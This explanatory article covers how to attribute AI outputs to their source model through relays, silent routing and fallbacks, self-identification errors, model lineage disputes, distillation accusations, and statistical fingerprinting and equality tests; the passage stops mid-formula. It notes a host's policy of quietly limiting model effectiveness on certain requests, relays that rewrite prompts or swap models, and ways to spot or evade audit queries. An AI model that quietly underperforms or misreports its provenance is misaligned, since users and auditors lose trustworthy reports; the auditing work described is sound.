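# Attributing AI outputs to their source model: legitimate uses, risks and provenance in agent pipelines

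## Why the model behind an AI output is often unknown

Attributing an AI output means working out which model, called the source model, produced it. The output may be a paragraph, a block of code or a command that an automated assistant ran. An attribution can identify a developer's family of models or one exact version, with more or less confidence. Attribution is needed because people usually reach large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, over a network and through other companies' products, where they see the product's name rather than the model's. The company behind the product may itself buy access from a reseller, and then it too relies on what it is told about the model.

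### How a model produces text

A language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers that training has set, and a program that computes with them. It works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. From the tokens so far the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The drawing is called sampling. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FDLLM*, write the whole process as

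$$y \sim P_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where x is the input, y the output and θ the weights. P is the output distribution: all the answers the model could give to x, each with its probability. The same model can therefore answer one question in two ways, and two different models can give the same answer, so a single short reply says little about the weights behind it.

Someone who holds the weights has white-box access and can compute these probabilities directly. Everyone else has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. Outsiders have only black-box access to the leading proprietary models, usually through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The network address that accepts the requests is called an endpoint.

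### From the user to the model and back

One typed sentence can lead an AI application to make dozens of model requests, and the application can send them to different models. Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to repair a program that no longer builds. The assistant is an application, and it adds a system prompt before the developer's message. This is a block of standing instructions that the user normally never sees. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives a one-line example that casts the model as a coding assistant specializing in Python, but commercial system prompts can run to many pages. The application also adds the earlier conversation, perhaps some files, and a list of tools the model may use. The output can then contain a tool call, a structured request to run a command or open a file. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the call and feeds the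 result back as new input. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) describes an agent as this loop of calling the model, running its tool calls and returning the results.

The application reads and can change everything that passes through it, and it chooses where to send each request. It may also change the destination without asking the user. In July 2026, for example, the upstream provider of the GPT 5.3 Codex model was returning errors, and GitHub automatically rerouted traffic while it waited for a fix (GitHub, 2026).

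Many applications connect to a model through a relay, a third-party service that passes requests on to one or more providers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons as lower prices, easier payment, or access to a model that its developer does not sell in the customer's region. Some relays, known as shadow APIs, sell such access on their own credentials and do not document the upstream route. The application sends the relay a model name, the messages and instructions, the tool permissions and the generation settings. This connection is encrypted only as far as the relay, which opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. As Xie and colleagues point out, the prompt, the response and every tool input and output therefore exist inside the relay as plain text.

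Such services normally work this way, and it need not imply ill intent. Some relays convert one provider's format into another's, answer a repeated question from a stored copy, or switch to a backup model that the customer has accepted. Because requests and answers pass through the relay, its operator can also rewrite the instructions, pick a cheaper model or edit the answer. Wu and colleagues note that when a request crosses more than one relay, the final response may reveal a problem without showing which intermediary caused it. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, adds less visible stages: gateways, logging components, and middleware that fills in default settings or inserts policy text.

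The host, the company whose machines run the weights, comes last. It may be the model's developer, a cloud firm or, if anyone can download the weights, any business with the hardware. The host also handles the request in readable form. It can store the weights at lower precision to save money, add its own instructions, or screen requests and treat some differently, which need not involve another model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's documentation for its Fable and Mythos models allowed for limiting their effectiveness, without notifying the user, on requests aimed at frontier model development. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible.

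The answer then passes back through the same intermediaries. In Fu and colleagues' notation, s is everything the intermediaries add to the input, and g is whatever they do to the output. When the user types a question x, the model θ produces an answer y drawn from P_θ(y | s, x), and the user receives g(y). The user knows only x and g(y), so anyone trying to infer θ from outside has to do so without knowing s or g.

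### The model name in the response

API responses normally include a field that names the model, but the last party to handle the response can write anything in that field. Wu and colleagues observe that a relay controls both the returned model name and the invoice, so the two can agree and both be wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, describe the problem in terms of the binding between the advertised model and the system that serves the request, which users cannot check directly.

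The source model can be unclear even when operators are honest, because a model name is often a label that can point to different models. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported that from 14 September 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek would answer every request addressed to its V4 Pro model with the smaller V4.1 Flash, at Flash's price. A customer who had tested a product on V4 Pro would then get Flash without changing any code. OpenAI warns customers of its security models in *Cybersecurity checks* that the model an alias points to can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for them.

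Anthropic's fallback system discloses in detail which model answered a request, though this disclosure can still fail. Several Claude models have safety classifiers, automatic filters that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers can opt in to having a declined request sent to another model within the same call, so a request for Claude Fable 5 may be answered by Claude Opus 4.8. The response then names the model that answered, marks the point of the handoff, and includes a record of every attempt.

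A streamed answer, which arrives piece by piece, has two source models if the classifier interrupts it partway through. The opening message has already named Fable 5, but Opus 4.8 continues the partial text. Software that reads only the opening message therefore attributes the rest of the answer to the wrong model.

Model switching is on by default in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users will see a notice and a label on the answer, and that a web page or file can trigger the switch, so the cause may be something the user didn't type. OpenAI did something similar in early 2026, when it sent flagged requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the request logs showed which model had responded, but only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice then. These disclosures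 go to whoever is directly connected to the provider. If there are two companies between the provider and an end user, the user sees the disclosures only if both companies pass them along.

### Asking the model

In January 2026 a user of Antigravity, Google's coding application, selected Claude Opus 4.5, asked which model was answering, and was told it was Claude Sonnet 4. In a forum post, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), the user asked whether the application had switched models and how anyone could verify it. A respondent in the thread said this was expected behavior, because the answer is often a guess based on training data unless the system prompt includes the version. The respondent had just asked the same question and received the answer "I'm Antigravity." For verification, the respondent referred the user to the model shown in the application's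 menu, but that label also comes from the operator.

A language model cannot read its own weights. Its answer to "which model are you?" is sampled from its output distribution like any other answer, and depends on its training text and the prompt. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls errors in these answers identity confusion and sorts them into types, from giving the wrong name to claiming to belong to the wrong company.

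Models still misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey posted online, put 32 short questions to each of 102 models, in English and Chinese and without a system prompt. Over a third of the models named another model at least once, and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its name as ChatGPT in one answer and its maker as DeepSeek in another. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used harder questions, hidden in stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up when a model was evasive. Across 16 models, the share of conversations with a plainly false self-identification ranged from 0% to 82%. Between two successive versions of the Kimi model, it fell from 61% to 11%.

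Both studies reached the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary, so something between the researchers and the models may have influenced some of the answers. The survey left out another 25 models because every available host added a hidden system prompt.

However, there is evidence that some models can identify their own family. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering), queried through their APIs, gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never their exact model names. The family name doesn't help a customer who has paid for the large model in a family and suspects they are getting a smaller one.

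Better self-knowledge in models would not solve the problem, because the prompt can determine the name a model gives. Anthropic advises developers who want Claude to identify itself correctly to include a sentence such as "The current model is Claude Opus 5.5" in the prompt. A relay could put that sentence in front of a cheaper model and would probably get the same reply. So the name a model gives, whether right or wrong, doesn't establish whether the operator is serving the advertised model.

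### Neighboring questions

Attribution to a model is easy to confuse with detecting AI-generated text, which means determining whether a machine wrote a text at all. Fu and colleagues treat naming the specific model as a finer-grained task. A detector can correctly classify an essay as machine-written without identifying the model. The bigger problem in practice is that a classifier whose only options are models will pick one even for a letter that a person wrote.

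Knowing who requested an output doesn't identify the model that produced it. OpenAI lets developers attach a "safety identifier" to each of their end users, so that after suspicious activity it can suspend one person's access without affecting the rest of the organization. The identifier ties a request to an account but carries no information about which model answered, and many accounts may share one model. An inquiry into a harmful output may well need to identify both the account and the model, using different records.

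It can also be unclear which training data shaped an output. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude on a massive scale to train rival models. If the accusation is correct, Moonshot's Kimi was trained partly on Claude's outputs, but Kimi is still the source model of any text it generates. People readily take Kimi's giving its name as Claude as proof of such training. A commenter on the survey of 102 models disagreed, saying that some models trained on data from before 2022, and never taught a name, will claim to be Siri or Alexa.

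### Who wants to know

Buyers have the most obvious interest in knowing which model they are using, since the price depends on the model and they test their products on a particular one. Researchers also need to know for their results to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a study used an endpoint of unknown origin, neither its authors nor its readers can tell whether the model in the title produced the data. Professional evaluators face the problem even with official access. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks in its main index fell back to Opus 4.8, and the published score combined results from both models.

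Someone investigating an incident, such as an agent deleting the wrong database, has to establish which model issued the command and whether anything altered the command on the way. Regulators and courts may need the same information. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission's rules on deception could cover poorly disclosed model substitutions, and that a party offering AI output as evidence may have to identify the system that generated it. Developers who license their models want to know who is reselling or building on them in violation of the terms.

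Competitors would like to know which model a rival's product runs on. Attackers would too, because they then know which weaknesses to try first. Fu and colleagues compare identifying the model behind an API to the reconnaissance at the start of a security assessment, when the tester works out which operating system a machine runs.

These parties can all use much the same tools. A test that lets a customer catch a reseller passing off a cheaper model also lets a stranger identify the model behind a product when the company has chosen not to disclose it. Records detailed enough to assign blame for a harmful step also reveal the design of the system that took it.

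## What counts as the source model

How precisely to name the model that produced an answer depends on how much detail the person asking needs. An attribution can name the source model at any of five levels, each of which leaves something unspecified.

| Level | What it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or family | A company, or one of its series of models, such as Moonshot's Kimi | Version and size |
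| Lineage | The earlier model whose weights the developer started from | All the training since then |
| Exact weights | One fixed set of numbers, called a checkpoint | How the host runs it |
| Serving configuration | The weights plus numerical precision, system prompt and sampling settings | Tools, filters and routing |
| Deployed system | Everything between the user's message and the answer, including any router | Which model answered a particular request |

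Lineage is probably the least familiar of these. A developer can start training a model from random weights or from weights that another company has published. In the second case, the new model descends from the published one, however much training changes the weights. Merging two models' weights or compressing a model also produces a descendant. A model in one company's family can therefore descend from another company's model.

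The serving configuration matters because the weights alone don't determine what a user sees. One sampling setting, the temperature T, turns the probability p_i of each candidate token into

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

so a host that sets T below 1 makes likely words likelier still, and the same weights produce more predictable text.

At the level of the deployed system there may be no single model to name. A router is a component that picks a model for each request. If it sends request x to model k with probability r_k(x), and model k has weights θ_k and hidden instructions s_k, the product's output distribution is

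$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k r_k(x)\, P_{\theta_k}(y \mid s_k, x).$$

Each answer normally comes from just one of the models, but the product's name refers to the whole sum.

### Which level a question needs

For billing, the source model is the specific set of weights served. DeepSeek's planned switch from V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash changed the weights and the price but not the developer or model family. Whether a license for published weights applies to a model depends on the model's lineage. If the license covers derived models, its terms still apply after a company trains the weights a little more and renames the model.

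The result of a safety evaluation depends on the whole configuration, and often on the deployed system. A tester who measures how often a model helps with dangerous requests gets a result for one system prompt, one temperature and one set of filters. Performance scores give a rough idea of how much configuration matters. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) lists two results under the name Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work: 58.0 inside Anthropic's Claude Code application and 65.4 in an optimized setup that Anthropic published.

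For a single output, a good default is to treat the weights alone as the source model, because the host used them to compute the tokens. But a licensor is interested in an earlier set of weights, which the product may no longer contain in their original form. A safety tester is interested in behavior, which a host can change without changing the weights.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 people argued over whether a new coding model was somebody else's, and the answer depends largely on the level at which the source model is identified. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding application, released Composer 2 on 19 March. The launch post presented it as Cursor's new model and named no outside base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

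Within hours a developer who posts as Fynn had found one. According to VentureBeat, Fynn passed Cursor's API traffic through a debugging proxy on a local machine and read the model identifier in an outgoing request: `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere is Cursor's corporate name, and Kimi K2.5 is a model whose weights Moonshot had published. The letters "rl" presumably stand for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL." (Accounts of the discovery differ. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees who examined the model.)

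A model name in API traffic is only a label, but this one was harder to dismiss than the name in an ordinary response because Cursor hadn't written it for customers and the host presumably needed it to find the right weights. The discovery also depended on an oversight by Cursor. Fynn noted that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well.

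Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different quantity. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog from the start."

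The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes how Cursor trained it further. The team first continued pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, on a large collection made up mostly of code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to update all of the model's parameters. Fynn was right about the lineage, but "just with RL" left out the continued pretraining. At the level of exact weights, Composer 2 is a different model from Kimi K2.5.

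Robinson's figure measures Kimi's share of the compute used to train Composer 2, not its share of what the model knows. A quarter of the compute could account for most of that knowledge, or for rather little. Kimi's share also shrinks with every further round of training, even though the model still descends from Kimi. Cursor states that its next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own part of the compute at 85%. If the two figures are comparable, Cursor's training went from three times the compute of the base to nearly six times.

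Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT license, which permits commercial use but includes an attribution clause, in the licensing sense of giving credit. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met this requirement at first. Moonshot made no such complaint. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it congratulated Cursor, said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation, and explained that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership." The statement establishes that Cursor had permission but doesn't mention the attribution clause, so it is unclear whether the partnership had replaced that obligation or Moonshot chose not to enforce it.

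Customers who paid for Composer 2 did get Composer 2, so they had no grounds to dispute a bill, but Cursor had not disclosed the model's lineage. VentureBeat also found no sign that Cursor offered the model outside its own application, so in practice an outside evaluator could test only the deployed system. The technical report's scores are likewise for Composer 2 "in our harness," the same harness in which Cursor had trained the model.

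### Rakuten AI 3.0 and HUMAIN M3

Two days before the Composer 2 launch, the Japanese internet company Rakuten had released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it promoted as the largest high-performance model in Japan. Rakuten credited "the open-source community" but named no particular source. Because Rakuten published the weights, developers could inspect the model without intercepting any traffic. According to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), they opened the accompanying configuration file within hours and found `deepseek_v3` as the model type. Coinlive adds that the size and the context length, the amount of text a model can process at once, also matched DeepSeek V3. Rakuten's model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

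The configuration file couldn't prove that the model descended from DeepSeek's. The model type tells the loading software which architecture to build, meaning how to arrange the layers, before it fills in the weights. DeepSeek-R1's configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains the same entry, though R1 and V3 have different weights. A company that trained a model from scratch using DeepSeek's published design could also end up with the same entry and sizes. Descent was the more likely explanation because training from scratch would be extremely expensive.

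The license provided better evidence. Huxiu reports that Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's MIT license file and released the model under Apache 2.0 in its own name. After the discovery, Rakuten added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. The notice is hard to explain if Rakuten had borrowed only a design, but it doesn't establish which DeepSeek checkpoint Rakuten started from.

People sometimes confuse architecture with lineage. Huxiu reports that developers examined a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, which said it had trained the model from scratch, and declared it to be DeepSeek because it used multi-head latent attention and a training method called GRPO. DeepSeek had described both techniques publicly, and using them doesn't transfer any weights. Sarvam's chief executive said the team admired and learned from DeepSeek, which is consistent with using its techniques without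 its weights.

The Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN released HUMAIN M3 on 2 September 2026. According to Huxiu, Sultan Alfaifi announced it as a "100% Saudi Model," and commenters soon objected that the Chinese company MiniMax had just released a model called M3. HUMAIN M3 had 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and Modular's *MiniMax M3* gives about the same numbers for MiniMax's model. Alfaifi then confirmed that HUMAIN M3 was built on MiniMax's M3.

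HUMAIN had not hidden the model's origin as Rakuten had, although Huxiu presents the case as another exposure. HUMAIN's announcement, as carried by GDN Online, describes a model "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax," built on the "MiniMax-M3 lineage" and trained further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. HUMAIN expected to publish the weights under MiniMax's license. The slogan was wrong about the model's lineage, and the announcement also makes it debatable who developed the model, because MiniMax may well have done the Arabic training if it delivered the model.

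An identifier in network traffic revealed the source model of Composer 2, a configuration file revealed that of Rakuten's model, and a pair of parameter counts prompted questions about the source of HUMAIN's. Each attribution was a good guess until the company's own admission made it reliable. None of the three relied on analyzing what the models wrote, although statistical tests for lineage exist.

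### A quantized copy

Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each rather than 16. The rounding changes the weights, but the host hasn't trained the copy to do anything new. It therefore makes more sense to name the original checkpoint as the source model, and give the precision as part of the serving configuration, than to treat every rounded copy as a separate source model. The precision should be stated whenever money is involved, because a buyer who paid for full precision and got 4 bits has a complaint even if the model name on the bill is correct.

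Even a named file can run at different precisions on different hardware. Hugging Face's *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4* gives instructions for running a 4-bit copy of Rakuten's model on several generations of Nvidia chips. Blackwell chips do the arithmetic in 4 bits, while the older Hopper and Ampere chips keep the weights packed in 4 bits but compute in a 16-bit format. Two hosts can therefore load the same file and get slightly different probabilities, which will sometimes lead to a different word. For most purposes this difference is too small to matter, but a test that compares exact probabilities could wrongly flag it as a change of model.

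### Undisclosed routing

A harder case is a product that quietly sends some requests to another company's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Moonshot of forwarding Kimi customers' requests to Claude and displaying Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period, the vast majority to Claude Opus, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

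Anthropic describes a more selective version at DeepSeek. DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that revealed the customer's software, and marked customers using an outside coding harness such as Claude Code or OpenCode. It then relayed requests from some of these customers to Claude Opus. If that is right, two people could send the same question to the same endpoint and get answers from different companies' models, depending on the program they used.

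These allegations come from a competitor, though one that could see the requests arrive. If they are true, the source model of a relayed answer is Claude Opus at the level of exact weights. The deployed system is still Moonshot's or DeepSeek's service, which includes a router that the customer doesn't know about. Both descriptions are needed, because someone comparing Kimi with Claude would want to discard the relayed answers, which Kimi's weights had no part in, while someone assessing the Kimi service as customers experienced it would have to count them.

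Privacy also depends on the full route a request takes. Anthropic says that an engineer working on a system for a large Chinese state-owned company sent internal code and live credentials from several firms to what was supposed to be Kimi, and that these ended up with Anthropic. The engineer could not have learned this from Kimi's weights.

### Distillation

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has weights θ and the student has weights φ, a simple form of the training adjusts φ to minimize

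$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log P_\phi(y \mid x)\right],$$

which means making the teacher's answers as probable as possible for the student. The student's output distribution moves toward the teacher's, but no weight passes from θ to φ. A student can thus come to resemble a model from which it doesn't descend.

Kimi K2.5 has been both an ancestor and a teacher of other models. Composer 2 descends from its weights. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used its outputs while fine-tuning a model called Inkling, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. This makes Kimi one of Inkling's teachers but not part of its lineage, so a license on Kimi's weights would apply to Composer 2's developer, while a condition on the use of its outputs would apply to Thinking Machines.

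The press sometimes confuses a model's teacher with the model it was built from. Huxiu says that Alpie, promoted as India's answer to DeepSeek, is simply DeepSeek R1. But it then explains that the underlying model began as one of Alibaba's Qwen models and was the student, with R1 as the teacher, which makes Alpie a Qwen model by lineage.

Resemblance is an uncertain guide, so it matters what evidence supports an accusation of distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the basis of account and network data, not any likeness between their models and Claude. It cites matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies that had seen the same activity. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated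 timing, and says it traced them to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in all.

Data like these can be good evidence of who sent the requests, but they are weaker evidence of how far the answers shaped a finished model, because that depends on how the company used the answers and on the rest of the model's training. Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that distillation takes up only a small part of the training process and that concerns about it are largely overblown. In September, Anthropic made a stronger claim about a different company, saying that Alibaba had converted Claude's reasoning transcripts into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

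None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation, but the Chinese government responded to later accusations. After American officials said that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3, released in July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied it. The ministry also called distillation widespread in both China and the United States, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, objected that there was no evidence for the claim. In September, the ministry responded to an advisory from several US agencies by calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use,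 Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The allegations against Moonshot involve both hidden routing and distillation, since Anthropic says that Moonshot saved some of the relayed exchanges and trained its own models on them. If so, an answer from Kimi that sounds like Claude could have come from Claude itself or from a Kimi model trained on Claude's outputs. To tell which, an investigator would need traffic records or a test that can distinguish Claude from a model trained on its outputs.

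## Inferring the model from its outputs

An investigator without traffic records has to rely on a model's answers to tell whether it is Claude or a model trained on Claude's answers. This can work because models' answers contain fingerprints, which are patterns that distinguish one model from others. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47 and Llama 3.3 favored 53.

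Investigators use fingerprints for three purposes. Identification means choosing which model from a list of candidates produced some outputs. Equality testing means checking whether an endpoint behaves like the reference, a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to serve. Lineage testing means checking whether one model descends from another.

A fingerprint that is good for one purpose can be bad for another. A lineage test should give the same result after a model is fine-tuned (trained a little further on new examples), while an equality test should detect the change. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that fingerprints built to survive such changes therefore have the opposite aim from an API audit.

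### Identification

Suppose an endpoint has returned outputs y₁ to yₙ to the inputs x₁ to xₙ, and the source is one of a set of candidate models. The basic rule is to pick the candidate with the highest likelihood, the one most likely to have given those outputs:

$$\hat{M} = \arg\max_{M} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_M(y_i \mid x_i).$$

If model A names 47 as its random number 80% of the time and model B does so 20% of the time, then three 47s in a row have probability 0.512 under A and 0.008 under B. That favors A by a factor of 64, so even a mild tendency becomes strong evidence after enough answers. But choosing the model most likely to have produced the answers always selects one from the list, even if the true source isn't on it, and ignores how common each candidate was before the answers were seen.

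Investigators with only black-box access usually can't compute P_M, so they collect sample answers from each candidate instead and look for patterns.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced an influential early tool that sends an application up to eight queries and passes the answers to a trained classifier. The queries are chosen to get different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and sampling settings. Questions about the model itself work well even when the answers are false. For example, models often output a false figure for the size of their training set, and the figure differs between versions. LLMmap identified 42 model versions, all from 2024 or earlier, with over 95% accuracy. A second version of the tool turns the answers into a numerical signature and compares it with stored signatures,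 to which those of new models can be added.

Because LLMmap's queries are fixed and rather odd, a provider could learn to recognize them and answer them with the genuine model. Bruckner's questions are harder to recognize. His ten tasks asked for a number, color, animal, city or coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. For most models, he repeated each of the 40 combinations 30 times and recorded how often each answer came up. Testing 165 models took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

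To compare two models' answers to one question, with frequencies p and q, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{m(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)\log_2\frac{q(a)}{m(a)}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the answer frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no answer in common. It is related to the likelihood rule but less strict. With only 30 samples, a candidate may never have given some answer that the suspect gives. A strict likelihood calculation would then rule the candidate out, while the divergence would rise only a little. Its median was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

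A model's family is harder to identify. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor, 59.5% of the assignments were right, against 18.4% by chance. Checking a single claimed identity worked better, with an equal error rate of 7.3% (the rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors). However, the genuine trials compared samples from a single collection run, which favors the test. The method also requires a direct answer, so Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o-series, and some flagship chat models that seemed to reason without showing it.

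An investigator often has only a text that somebody else requested. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with ordinary answers to 799 mostly open-ended prompts. The researchers trained a simple classifier on layout, grammar, word choice and meaning. It identified the right model for 81% of answers when the candidates were eight models from different families, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase every answer, and removed formatting, punctuation, capital letters and the opening and closing words. Accuracy fell to 56%, still far above chance.

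Closely related models were much harder to separate. For pairs of Llama models, the classifier was right 61% to 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. Accuracy also depended on the task. On prompts from a source the classifier had not seen in training, it was 95% for arguments and advice but only 36% when the models had rewritten a supplied text, which leaves little room for their own habits of writing. Accuracy was also low on short texts, at 22% to 27% for 50 words of paraphrased and stripped text.

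Modarres and colleagues also tested whether a distilled student model can be told from its teacher. Given single answers, the classifier told the two apart 75% of the time with a Llama pair, 78% with a Gemma pair and over 99% with a Mistral pair. This suggests a possible test for the dispute over Kimi. An investigator could run a published version of Kimi on their own hardware, collect answers from Claude through Anthropic's API, and train a classifier to tell the two models' answers apart. The test would work only if the published version is close enough to the one that Moonshot serves.

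### Equality testing

An equality test needs no list of candidates. Let P be the output distribution of the reference and Q that of the suspect endpoint. The test starts from the null hypothesis that they are the same,

$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the test},$$

and rejects it if the samples differ by more than chance would explain. At the usual 5% significance level, the test should wrongly reject about one in twenty endpoints that really are the same. Its power is the probability of catching a given real difference. A rejection doesn't identify the model behind the endpoint, and a failure to reject may only mean that there were too few samples.

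Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed API auditing in these terms and measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how alike two outputs are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

Some authors call this the squared MMD. If the endpoints are the same, two outputs from one endpoint are on average no more alike than one output from each, so the terms cancel.

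The calculation is easy to follow when there are only a few possible outputs. Suppose a model can schedule a meeting with any of three equivalent calendar tools. The reference picks them with frequencies 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the suspect with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Let k be 1 if two choices match and 0 if they don't. Two choices by the reference match with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. Two by the suspect match with probability 0.54, and one from each with probability 0.24. The MMD is therefore 0.66 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.72. With this kernel it always equals the squared distance between the two lists of frequencies:

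$$(0.8-0.2)^2 + (0.1-0.7)^2 + (0.1-0.1)^2 = 0.72.$$

A tester sees samples rather than true frequencies, and samples differ by chance. If two identical endpoints both had the reference's frequencies, and the tester drew n = 50 choices from each, the squared distance would average

$$\frac{2\left(1-\sum_a p_a^2\right)}{n} = \frac{2\,(1-0.66)}{50} \approx 0.014.$$

The observed distance is about fifty times larger. To get an exact threshold without knowing the true frequencies, the tester can run a permutation test, which pools all 100 choices, splits them at random into two groups of 50, and recomputes the distance. Here the pool contains 50, 40 and 10 choices of the three tools, and the distance between random groups averages about 0.023. After a thousand random splits, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if the observed distance exceeds 95% of the random ones.

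Exact matching is of little use for longer texts, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues' kernel instead counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. They asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and compared up to 50 tokens of each continuation. With 10 samples per prompt, the test's median power to detect quantized and watermarked copies was 77.4%.

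The test's power varied a great deal with the type of change. In a harder version that compared characters rather than tokens, the test always detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, but it flagged an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected for a perfect copy. It often detected fine-tuning after just 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

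Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test to need only one answer per prompt from the suspect endpoint. The auditor runs the reference locally and generates m answers to the same prompt. Every answer gets a score s, which depends on how surprising its words are to the reference. For each token, the auditor finds its position in the reference's list of likeliest next tokens, takes the logarithm and averages over the answer. The suspect's answer then gets a rank between 0 and 1:

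$$r = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s > s_j\} + U \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s = s_j\}\right),$$

where s_j is the score of the reference's j-th answer and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

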